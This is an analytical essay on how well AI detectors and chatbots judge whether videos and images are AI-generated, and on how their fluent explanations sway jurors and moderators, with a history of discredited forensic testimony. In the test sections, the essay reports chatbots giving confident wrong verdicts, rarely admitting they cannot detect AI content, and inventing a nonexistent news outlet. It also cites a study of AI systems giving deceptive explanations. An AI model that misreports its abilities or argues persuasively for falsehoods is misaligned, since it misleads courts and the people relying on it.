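A percentage in a chatbot's reply needs even more caution. When Liang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a rating along with a verdict, it rated a generated video above its real counterpart about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet it called almost every video "real". A lawyer quoting the rating could have given a different impression from one quoting the verdict in the same answer.

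### Tests of chatbots

The NewsGuard test of Sora videos shows how much a measured error rate depends on the test's design. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that the analysts asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each of 20 videos, for 40 prompts per chatbot. When the videos had no Sora logo, Grok failed on 38 prompts (95 percent), ChatGPT on 37 (92.5 percent) and Gemini on 31 (77.5 percent). When the logo was left in place, ChatGPT failed 7.5 percent of the time and Gemini never failed. Grok attributed one video with the logo to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

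The test counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which is reasonable for a user who wants to know but mixes ignorance with error. The 40 answers cover 20 videos, so they are not 40 independent trials. More importantly, every video was fake, so a chatbot that always answered "fake" would have scored perfectly. The test gives a false-negative rate but no false-positive rate, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires both.

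The chatbots rarely disclosed that they could not detect AI-generated content, doing so in between 2.5 and 13 percent of the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", a statement that may be more useful to a trial lawyer than the failure rates.

Liang and colleagues published a larger test in August 2026 that includes genuine footage. They took 1,830 real clips and gave the first frame of each, with a written description, to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. The real and fake clips therefore share scenes, and the team encoded them all in the same format so that models could not use the file type as a clue. GPT-5.5 caught between 2.9 and 4.4 percent of the fakes, depending on the prompt, and accepted more than 99 percent of the real clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten general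 models, with a balanced accuracy of about 63 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine clips accepted, so guessing gives 50 percent. Gemini scored 74.5 percent on clips from the generator LTX and 54.3 percent on clips from Seedance 2.0. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, and these rates may not describe them.

The wording of the prompt could reverse the result. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, caught 85 percent of the fakes when the prompt asked for a simple choice, but only 5.5 percent when it asked for a diagnosis. Results for Gemini and GPT-5.5 changed much less. GPT-5.5 was consistent because it tended to answer "real", so consistent answers are not necessarily accurate.

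### Tests of specialised detectors

The hardest recent test of detectors is *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, November 2026). It used 10,000 videos, 70 percent of them wholly or partly AI-made, and put each through 1 to 20 rounds of the compression that X, TikTok, WhatsApp and three other platforms apply. The correct answers stayed on a server so that developers could not train on them. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine videos, none of the 18 detectors caught more than 15 percent of the fakes, and the best of the five that write explanations, Skyra-RL, caught 11 percent.

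*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 commercial, open-source and general tools on the same 100 images, chosen for difficulty. Of the images, 79 were fake and 21 genuine, so a tool that labelled every image fake would have been 79 percent accurate. GLM-5.2, a general model, came close to doing that. It called all 21 genuine images fake but was still 71 percent accurate.

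The table gives results at each tool's own cut-off. The last column is the share of fakes caught divided by the share of genuine items called fake.

| Tool | Test | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Liu and colleagues, videos | 74% | 44% | 1.7 |
| WaveRep | same | 12% | 0.5% | about 24 |
| Skyra-RL (writes explanations) | same | 28% | 2.5% | 11 |
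| BusterX++ (writes explanations) | same | 9% | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| Neural Defend | Deshmukh and colleagues, images | 99% | 14% | 7 |
| Reality Defender | same | 84% | 10% | 9 |
| Gemini | same | 52% | 5% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | same | 35% | 0% | no figure possible |
| GPT | same | 23% | 10% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | same | 90% | 100% | 0.9 |

WaveRep misses 88 percent of the fakes, but a flag from it is better evidence that a video is fake than a flag from D3, which catches six times as many. WaveRep's "genuine" verdict barely changes the odds that a video is fake, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89. A party who tells a judge that software "found no sign of AI" in a reposted video may be offering a result that the software returns for nearly every video.

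The image figures rest on only 21 genuine pictures, so one mistake moves the false-positive rate by almost 5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged none of them, which would make its likelihood ratio infinite. That can't be right, because zero errors in 21 tries is consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as 13 percent. Hive also flagged none of the genuine pictures and caught 30 percent of the fakes, yet it misjudged the genuine video of Netanyahu in the café. A tester needs about 300 genuine files without a single error to support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1 percent.

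People judging by eye do not do much better than detectors. Liu and colleagues asked 225 people to label 22 clips, and the participants were no more accurate than if they had called every clip fake. The 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the undergraduates. In the crisis-video test, reviewers recognised 60 percent of the generated clips and called 23 percent of the real ones generated, a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

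### Why laboratory accuracy falls in the field

Developers often test detectors on files straight from the generator. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that such results may not carry over to images that have been compressed, captured as screenshots or photographed from another screen. The detector LAA-Net fell from 99 to 69 percent when *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) moved it from benchmark data to social-media deepfakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors were roughly half as good at ranking fakes above real media when tested on deepfakes shared online in 2024, and that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on the same collection.

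Liu and colleagues separated two of the causes by testing the same videos before and after compression. They measured AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine video, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Skyra-RL's AUC fell from 0.74 on an older benchmark to 0.63 on the new videos before any compression, so unfamiliar generators and scenes caused most of its decline. WaveRep's fell only from 0.98 to 0.93 at that step, then dropped to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of reposting. WaveRep relies on faint, fine-grained patterns that generators leave in smooth areas such as sky and smoke. Platforms compress videos by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, which removes these patterns. After 20 rounds, the noise in a real frame and in its AI-made counterpart looked nearly the same.

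Detectors that write explanations also catch fewer fakes after videos are reposted. Liang and colleagues simulated reposting by converting the videos, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding a news-style badge. Across five configurations of such detectors, the share of fakes caught fell from 46 percent to 1.4 percent. The badge changed nothing in the scene, and a forger can add one in a minute, but it alone lowered the share from 30 percent after conversion to 14 percent. It also made the detectors more likely to accept genuine clips.

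Ordinary phone footage can cause false positives. Autofocus that shifts back and forth, skewed fast motion, coloured fringes and grain in low light all resemble the traces that some detectors use to identify fakes. D3's false-positive rate rose by 39 percentage points on genuine videos with these effects. Skyra-RL's detection rate for fakes was 12.6 percentage points lower on videos showing surveillance footage, war, crime, accidents or disasters, which make up much of what courts and moderators argue about. Liu and colleagues think the low quality and chaotic motion of these videos match the patterns such a detector uses to classify footage as real.

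Some of a detector's laboratory accuracy can come from information other than the picture. The detector Skyra receives a set of video frames with the time of each one written beside it. Liang and colleagues found that Skyra-RL caught 38 percent of one generator's clips when their lengths varied, and 98 percent when every clip ran for about five seconds. They then replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. The advantage of five-second clips shrank from 43 points to 1.4, and the detector's average balanced accuracy fell from 69.5 to 54.9 percent. In its training data, a final time of exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was labeled real or fake. A vendor who tested only on five-second clips could honestly report very high accuracy, and an explanation about lighting or motion would leave out much of the reason for it.

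The result can also depend on which copy of an image the examiner tests. In *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected 9,646 online copies of 162 viral images and explain that one detector can give very different scores to different copies of the same picture. The oldest or largest copy is not always the least damaged. Their method scores all the copies and gives the degraded ones less weight, which improved balanced accuracy by about 8 percent on average compared with averaging the scores equally. However, the scores are not independent evidence, because every copy descends from the same original.

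Better training narrows the gap somewhat. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, detectors trained on a more varied and regularly updated collection generally held up well on real-world files. An examiner still needs error rates for the detector in use on files like the one in dispute.

### A disclosure sheet

An examiner could record all this on one page. Most of the entries come from the tests above, but repeat-run agreement needs explaining. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so a second run on the same file can produce other reasons or even another verdict. The examiner should run the file perhaps 20 times with the same settings and report every result, since a person who reports only one run may have picked it from several. Detection rates hardly changed when Liang and colleagues produced fresh versions of the fake videos, but that tested randomness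 in the generators, so a vendor can't cite it as evidence that its detector gives the same answer twice.

The example entries below are invented. The last column refers to five reliability factors for machine opinions. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, proposed them in a comment that appears in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

| Entry | Invented example | Innocence Project factor |
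|---|---|---|
| Software and settings | Version 4.2, run on 3 November 2026, cut-off 0.5, full prompt attached | None directly |
| File examined | Copy from a messaging app, about five reposts; original unavailable | Use in a domain where the system has proved accurate |
| Test data and resemblance to the case | 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake phone videos, nine generators; none filmed at night, unlike the exhibit | Data representative of the case |
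| Verdict errors | Caught 900 of 1,000 fakes, flagged 50 of 1,000 genuine videos; likelihood ratio 18 | Adequate validation and suitable measures |
| Statement errors | Two people checked 600 statements; 150 did not match the video | None directly |
| Meaning of the score | Calibrated on a set that was half fake | Suitable measures |
| Repeat runs on this file | 17 "fake", 3 "genuine"; the shadow appears in 9 of 20 explanations | Errors or inconsistencies in the specific run |
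| Known failure conditions | Catches 35% of fakes after five reposts; false alarms unchanged at 5% | Use in a domain where the system has proved accurate |
| Who tested it | Vendor; a university repeated the test on 400 files | Independent testing and peer review |

The Project's remaining factor is whether the documented testing is a sufficient basis for the particular inference in the case. This is the most demanding of the five, and the difference between the two error rates matters here. A low verdict error rate can support "the video is probably fake" but not "the video is fake because the shadow is wrong", for which the relevant evidence is the statement errors and the hiding tests. None of the five factors mentions written reasons, so a court that used them alone could accept a well-tested verdict and admit an untested explanation along with it.

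The factors go further than the sheet because they cover how the developers trained the system as well as how they tested it. The examiner may have no way to learn this about a commercial tool, in which case the honest entry is "unknown." Deshmukh and colleagues describe an industry with limited public documentation, where outsiders rarely check the advertised accuracy figures. The Project would also refuse machine opinions without an expert who can speak to the system's design, error rate and validation. A sheet can't replace that expert because nobody can cross-examine it. Error rate is already one of the Daubert factors, so the expert should expect questions about it.

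The version entry prevents disputes about what was tested. When Full Fact published its chatbot results, Google objected that the test had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the test differed from ordinary use of ChatGPT and used links to posts instead of the files themselves. Full Fact can't tell which version people are using in an app. Nobody can settle these disputes unless each side records the version, date, access route and input.

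The headline ratio of 18 on the invented sheet does not apply to this exhibit, because the file has been reposted about five times. Under that condition, the detector catches only 35 percent of fakes while still flagging 5 percent of genuine videos, a ratio of 7. In the pool of 1,000 videos with 100 fakes, it would flag 35 fakes and 45 genuine videos, so a flag would be wrong more often than right.

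## How fluent explanations change readers' trust

A juror or moderator may never hear that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 7, but will certainly read the software's explanation about the shadow under the chin. The explanation could help readers accept the software's correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. It could also make them accept more of its verdicts, whether or not they are correct.

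The difference is easy to miss because, with a good detector, people who believe it more are also right more often. The invented detector flags 135 of 1,000 disputed videos, 90 of them correctly. Suppose moderators agree with 60 percent of its flags, whether or not the flags are right. They accept 54 correct flags and reject 18 wrong ones, so they judge 72 videos correctly. If explanations raise agreement to 80 percent for both correct and wrong flags, moderators judge 81 correctly, although they are no better at spotting errors. On reposted copies, only 35 of the detector's 80 flags are right, and the same rise in agreement lowers the number of correct judgements from 39 to 37. In both cases, moderators accept 36 wrong flags instead of 27. An experiment with an accurate tool can therefore find that explanations improve people's accuracy, while the same explanations reduce it for people using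 a poorer tool.

### Experiments with deepfakes

This pattern may have appeared in an experiment in which 381 UK residents judged face images with help from an AI detector. According to *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations in Deepfake Image* (2026), visual explanations significantly raised both accuracy and trust but did not improve appropriate reliance. People often followed the detector when it was wrong, and they also often ignored it when it was right.

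Those explanations were visual. Researchers who test written explanations of deepfakes have mostly asked people what they think of the text. *LayLens* (2025) describes a system that rewrites a technical explanation in simpler words and shows a reconstruction of what the original image may have looked like. Fifteen people tried it on ten images each. They reported that the simpler text took less mental effort in 81 percent of comparisons, and 80 percent of participants felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. They did not rate the simpler text as significantly more accurate. Because every image was manipulated, the survey could not show whether people would believe a false claim that a genuine photo was fake.

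In another small test, three computer-vision experts rated a system's explanations about as highly as ones that people had written. The developers used only images that the system had classified correctly, because they wanted to measure the quality of the text separately from detection (*Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, 2026). That choice is reasonable for a developer, but it leaves out the most important case for a court, a well-written explanation of a wrong verdict. Narang and colleagues, who organised the 2026 deepfake-explanation competition, also leave to future work whether explanations help people verify and act on a verdict.

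### Written reasons for answers that readers cannot check

The best evidence on written explanations comes from outside media authentication. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high-school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, each with an AI model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The participants could follow an argument but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

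The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either a written case for the answer, cases for and against it, the text the model had generated while working on the problem (its reasoning trace), or a summary of that text. The column for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two, because half the answers were wrong.

| What readers saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
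|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Cases for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |

Palod and colleagues call the reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. But in their results, the written case raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5, so these readers were slightly better at telling the two apart. With at most 200 judgements per group, that gain is only about nine more correct judgements, and the largest gain in the table is about 13. Differences this small could easily be chance. A judge should worry that readers who had a good-sounding argument in front of them, and money at stake, still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

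An AI model can also argue for something false because somebody told it to. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading feedback from an AI system. Deceptive explanations left their ratings 14 percentage points less accurate than ratings without feedback, because participants believed false headlines more and true ones less. Detectors aren't instructed to deceive, but a litigant can ask a chatbot to list reasons why a genuine video is fake, then present the answer without the prompt.

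### Whether people can judge the media themselves

A misleading explanation might be less persuasive to jurors when it concerns a video than when it concerns a physics exam problem they can't solve, because they can watch the video themselves. If they could tell by watching that it was genuine, a fluent argument against it would do little harm.

In *The Authentication Illusion*, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), reports that participants did modestly but significantly worse than chance overall. They were at chance for images and audio and below chance for video and text. Legal training gave no advantage. Participants were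 most confident about the kind of media they judged worst. Doing the task lowered their confidence, but the drop had little to do with how well they had done.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. People too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine, and too readily dismissed genuine video and text as fabricated. An explanation that calls a fake photograph real or a genuine video fake therefore reinforces a mistake readers already tend to make. Calling genuine video fake also adds to the liar's dividend, which lets liars dismiss real evidence as fabricated.

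Other experiments give somewhat better results for people, probably because they used easier fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) built a set of photographs like those in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They paired 200 authentic pictures with 1,200 synthetic ones from six image generators. The 136 lay participants were right 64.8 percent of the time overall, but only 48.5 and 51.0 percent of the time on the two strongest generators, about what guessing would give. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged talking-head deepfakes, then judged the same videos again in a procedure that included corrective feedback. Accuracy rose from 63 to 68 percent on one of the two collections, though some of the gain may come from remembering the videos. Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about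 12 points throughout.

None of these participants had the phone, eyewitness or second recording that a court usually has, so the results show what people can learn from looking and listening alone. An explanation about shadows and skin texture also prompts people only to look and listen. A juror who looks at the chin and agrees that it seems odd has therefore added little to what the software wrote.

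### Why the text persuades

Part of the effect comes from the prose being easy to read. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) describes how processing fluency, the subjective ease of taking something in, shifts people's judgements of truth and trust. Fluency in a human expert is some evidence of competence, because people who can talk clearly about video compression have usually studied it. A language model writes just as smoothly about a fault that isn't in the picture as about one that is. Narang's five finalists all scored far higher for readability than for visual evidence. One of those teams concedes in *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) that training its system to score higher on simplicity did not necessarily make the text more useful to ordinary people.

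Specific detail affects trust separately. A person who mentions the shadow under the chin has normally looked at the chin, and readers assume the same of a language model, whose text may describe something that had no influence on the verdict. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment on spotting deceptive writing in which highlighting random words in the text significantly raised people's trust in the machine's prediction. Palod and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that users who saw unfaithful explanations in isolation trusted them as much as faithful ones.

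Raters may also like detail for good reasons. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), thirty people compared the detailed explanations in the benchmark behind Narang's competition with explanations that people had written. They preferred the benchmark's text 62 percent of the time and the human text 30 percent. The gap was widest on specificity, at 67 to 25 percent, but the raters also more often thought that the benchmark's text contained fewer unsupported claims. These explanations had an advantage that a detector in a real dispute lacks, since the people who built the benchmark knew what they had asked the image editor to change when they made the fakes.

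Readers also defer to machines simply because they are machines. In the 2018 experiment, highlighting the words that supported the prediction produced about as much trust as telling people that the model was right about 87 percent of the time. It is reasonable to defer to a machine that does better than people, and in that task, where the machine was far better, the people who trusted it more were also more accurate. But the highlighting didn't show how often the model was right, so readers could have given the same trust to a model that was right half the time.

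Finally, an AI-written explanation cannot be questioned on the witness stand. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, contrasts a police sketch artist, whom a lawyer can cross-examine in front of a jury, with a machine that produces a sketch. An honest human examiner hesitates, or admits that the copy is too compressed to say much about the skin. Generated text usually keeps the same tone for its strongest and weakest points. The nearest substitute for hesitation is how much the verdicts and reasons vary when the model is run repeatedly on the same file, but a jury cannot see that variation in a single printout. Human experts can also be confident and wrong, and juries have heard much overstated forensic testimony, but the opposing lawyer can at least ask those experts what would change their minds.

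### When explanations help

The case against explanations is weaker when readers can use the information in them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI model helped people make decisions. In one, people tried to identify deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text expressed positive or negative sentiment, and most of the explanations added almost nothing that could complement their own judgement. Explanations seem to help when they give readers information that they lack and can act on, and to do little when readers already know it. They may do harm when readers have to take the information on faith.

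*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people checked facts with advice from an AI system. They overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the advice was right and whether or not they also saw an explanation. They also found explanations helpful, particularly when the advice was correct or highly confident. People who said they relied heavily on the AI system tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. This correlation does not show that reading explanations made anyone more dependent on the system.

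For an authenticity dispute, this suggests separating details by how long they take to check. With a still frame, a juror can check "The wall clock has two minute hands" in two seconds, and if the clock is normal, the juror has learned that the text is unreliable. The juror can't check "The noise in the sky lacks the pattern of a camera sensor" and can only decide whether to believe it. Even a visible oddity can have an innocent cause. A juror can confirm that a hand looks blurred but still needs to know how often genuine phone videos blur hands.

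Some readers distrust machine output from the start, which can also lead them to the wrong conclusion. In the experiment with 381 UK residents, people rejected correct advice as well as accepting wrong advice. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* reports a study in which 292 people in the UK saw a detection tool's correct verdict on disinformation images. How far they relied on it to revise their own judgements depended on how realistic the image looked and how confident they had been. A victim of fabricated messages could therefore lose a case because a jury dismissed a correct detection result. A safeguard that only lowers trust would make that more likely.

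### Testing the remedies

Showing people the media before the verdict takes little effort, and there is a good statistical reason to try it. Suppose an examiner is right 65 percent of the time, a detector is right 78 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right about 87 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.78 / (0.65 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.22)). If the examiner reads the explanation first and goes along with it, the two will always agree but will be right only 78 percent of the time, so the examiner appears to give a second opinion without adding any accuracy.

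Tan and colleagues found that the errors of people and AI models were largely uncorrelated. The four AI models' errors were strongly correlated with one another, so a second chatbot is a poor independent check. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining separate human and AI judgements instead of giving people the AI's advice, and reports that this improves accuracy. Its data include an experiment in which people rated deepfake videos on a slider and could adjust their answer after seeing the prediction of a model that was 78 percent accurate.

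The benefit depends on the person having some skill. If the examiner in the example were guessing, the examiner and the software would be right only 78 percent of the time when they agreed, and the result would be about the same with an ordinary juror from Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study. The effect of presentation order may also vary by setting. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) compared advice shown while people were deciding with advice given separately, and concluded that the right arrangement depends on the context. This remedy therefore suits forensic examiners and trained moderators better than jurors. An examiner can write down what is visible in the file, sign and date the note, and only then run the software.

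Stating the uncertainty is a more limited remedy. A warning such as "moderate confidence" might lead readers to rely on the software less overall, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI system's confidence without making their decisions more accurate. The fact-checking experiment with 208 people compared ordinary explanations of the verdict with explanations of why the AI system was uncertain, and participants still looked to the evidence first. An uncertainty statement is also only as reliable as its calibration, and percentages in chatbot replies are usually uncalibrated.

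Showing readers the case against an answer as well as the case for it looks more promising. In the exam experiment, readers who saw both cases accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47 percent compared with 58 percent for readers who saw only the case in favour. They also accepted fewer right answers, 68 percent compared with 75. The two-sided text helped most when readers doubted that they could solve the problem themselves, and nearly everyone who looks at a good deepfake is in that position. Each group had only 25 people, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm these differences, and accepting 47 percent of wrong answers is still not a success.

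The opposing reading is also a quick test of the exhibit, even if it has no effect on jurors. The opponent can give the same system the same file and ask for the best case that the video is genuine. If the second explanation is as specific and convincing as the first, the quality of the writing is no reason to believe either, and the parties have to argue about the error rate or whatever a person can check. The proponent should not request this text, since they could easily ask for a weak opposing case.

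In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had three new drafts of proposed Rule 707 before it. The rule would hold AI output offered without an expert to the standards for expert testimony. The notes to two of the drafts suggest that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence "is subject to error" and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The reason given is that jurors can weigh a human expert's answers under cross-examination, while the weight of AI output is harder to attack. The third draft requires an expert whom the opponent can cross-examine at trial, and its note does not suggest an instruction. The version published earlier for comment, in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, did not suggest one either. The committee has since revised the rule and postponed it for further study, according to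 its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

The closest evidence on whether such an instruction would work comes from experiments that warn people about a deepfake video. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with about a thousand participants, in which a warning made people think a witness's video was much more likely to be a deepfake and rate it as less reliable. But participants also thought the video was more likely to be fake when the witness had a British accent instead of an Indian one, so their suspicion did not depend only on evidence of fabrication.

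Changing the final decision is harder. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes experiments in which participants were warned that a video was a deepfake and then judged whether the man in it was guilty of a crime. The video still influenced them. Jurors might similarly agree that a detector can err and still remember the shadow under the chin when they vote. However, the participants were individual adults answering online questionnaires, and a jury might or might not correct itself by deliberating. The warnings were also about the video, while the proposed instruction is about a machine's opinion of it.

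The suggested wording guards only against too much trust. Since people also reject correct advice, a neutral instruction would be better, telling jurors that machine output is subject to error and that they should not assume it is either reliable or unreliable. Jurors would still have no way to judge its reliability, so the judge could add figures for files like the exhibit, for example that after five reposts the detector flags 35 of every 100 fakes and 5 of every 100 genuine videos. The judge could also tell jurors that the software's ability to describe a fault is no evidence that the fault affected its result.

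## What earlier forensic technologies show about accepting opinions before testing

For much of the twentieth century, forensic examiners told American juries that a hair, a bite mark or a fingerprint came from the defendant, and described the features that had convinced them. Hardly anyone had measured how often such examiners were wrong. When researchers did, they found that fingerprint examination was fairly reliable, hair comparison was much less reliable than its reputation suggested, and bite-mark analysis was unreliable.

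DNA testing prompted much of this research by clearing people whom juries had convicted with the help of the older methods. By the time the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed this history in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), DNA had exonerated 342 people, including 20 who had been sentenced to death. In many of those cases, an expert had told the jury that similar features in two samples tied the defendant to the crime with a high degree of certainty.

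### Hair comparison and the FBI's review

A hair examiner compares a hair from the crime scene with one from the suspect under a microscope, looking at features such as colour and thickness. Early studies suggested a false-positive rate of about 1 in 40,000. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 170 comparisons from the agency's criminal cases. Examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of them, and in nine of those 80 (11 percent) the hairs came from different people.

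That 11 percent is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which depends partly on how often the police had the right suspect, so it is not a false-positive rate. But at a rate of 1 in 40,000, even one false match in 170 comparisons would have been surprising. The examiners may have described the hairs accurately. PCAST points out that two people's hairs can share features by chance, and the early studies had badly underestimated how often this happens.

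Hair examiners' testimony went further than their comparisons could support. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes examiners who linked a hair to one person and excluded everyone else, and others who attached a statistical weight to the match. In 2012, the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The review followed the exoneration of three men and covered cases from before 2000, when DNA analysis of hair became routine at the FBI, according to Global News' *FBI, Justice Department pledge review after flawed hair analysis*.

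By March 2015 the reviewers had examined 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports erroneous statements in 257 of them, including 33 of the 35 that ended in a death sentence. Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 FBI analysts had made such statements in testimony or lab reports, so a few careless individuals can't explain the problem. An erroneous statement does not prove that a defendant was innocent, since there may have been other evidence, but the correction came at least 15 years after the testimony. WBAI's *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit*, which gives a slightly lower count of 32 death sentences, reports that 14 of those defendants had already been executed or had died in prison.

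The FBI's bullet-lead analysis failed in a similar way. From the 1960s until 2005, the Bureau measured the chemical elements in bullets to decide whether a crime-scene bullet came from the same box as a suspect's ammunition. A 2004 National Research Council report found the measurements reliable but the inference unsupported, because a single batch of lead could yield from 12,000 to more than 35 million indistinguishable bullets. An AI-written explanation can fail for the same reason. It may correctly describe a blurred background, but the blur is weak evidence of whether a video is authentic until someone has counted how many genuine videos have one.

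### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI for help. A computer search of a database covering more than 47 million people returned a list of candidates that included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match with "100 percent certainty", and two colleagues agreed.

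The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports that the FBI laboratory identified a fingerprint as Mayfield's on 19 March, and the FBI put him under 24-hour surveillance. The Spanish police said on 13 April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI arrested him as a material witness on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield was released the next day, and the FBI apologized.

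The examiner had supported the match with enlargements that marked 15 points of similarity between the two prints, the sort of explanation a careful judge would ask for. Ten of the points were real features of the Madrid print, and other examiners later used them to identify Daoud. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found no evidence that the examiner had noticed any of the five before he saw Mayfield's print. He had worked backwards from Mayfield's clear print, finding its features in blurred parts of the one from Madrid. A third of his stated reasons therefore came from the conclusion they were supposed to support. A language model can make the same mistake if it receives a score of 0.94 for "fake" and then cites a shadow as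 the reason.

The error came to light because the Spanish police kept looking and found the right man, not because anyone spotted it in the chart. The second and third FBI examiners already knew the first one's answer. Kenneth Moses, an expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers selected, also agreed with the match, and later explained that he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight such details. His experience could not show how often such coincidences occur. Expectations about Mayfield may also have delayed the discovery. He was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute, and the Los Angeles Times (2006) quotes the inspector general's account of an examiner who admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about someone "like the 'Maytag repairman.'"

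The database search also contributed. It returns the prints most similar to the one in question, so when the true source is not in the database, the candidates are the people whose prints are most likely to mislead an examiner. An examiner who had spent 14 years on a certification board told the inspector general's office that he had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications there, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. A litigant who asks ten chatbots about a video and submits the most damning answer without disclosing the other nine is also selecting for error.

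### What the 2009 and 2016 reports demanded

In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a broader study that Congress had ordered in 2005. It found that much forensic evidence reached criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing". Many disciplines had no settled way to measure errors and no studies of how often the features they relied on occur.

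PCAST turned that criticism into two requirements. A method has foundational validity if studies by more than one group have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its use. It has validity as applied if the examiner has shown an ability to use it, actually did so in this case, and reports error rates from samples like those in the case. Experience, certification and agreement among practitioners cannot replace measured error rates. Without those rates, PCAST considers an examiner's statement that two samples look alike scientifically meaningless.

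For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST asks for black-box studies. Researchers give many examiners many pairs of samples whose true origin the researchers know, then count the errors, without needing to know how anyone reached an answer. Such studies also suit AI detectors. PCAST would validate an automated method by checking each of its steps, but a neural network has no sequence of meaningful steps to check, so for this purpose it is more like an examiner's private judgement than a laboratory protocol.

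The table gives PCAST's findings in 2016. The figures in brackets are the highest rates consistent with each study.

| Method | Finding | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid | Chance matches extremely rare; laboratory mistakes more likely |
| DNA from complex mixtures, read by software | Valid within limits: three people, the smallest contributor at least 20% | Not established outside those limits |
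| Fingerprints | Valid, with a substantial false-positive rate | 1 in 604 (1 in 306) in an FBI study; 1 in 24 (1 in 18) in another |
| Firearms | Not yet established, with only one suitable study | 1 in 66 (1 in 46) |
| Shoeprints, matched to one shoe by wear marks | Not valid | No suitable studies |
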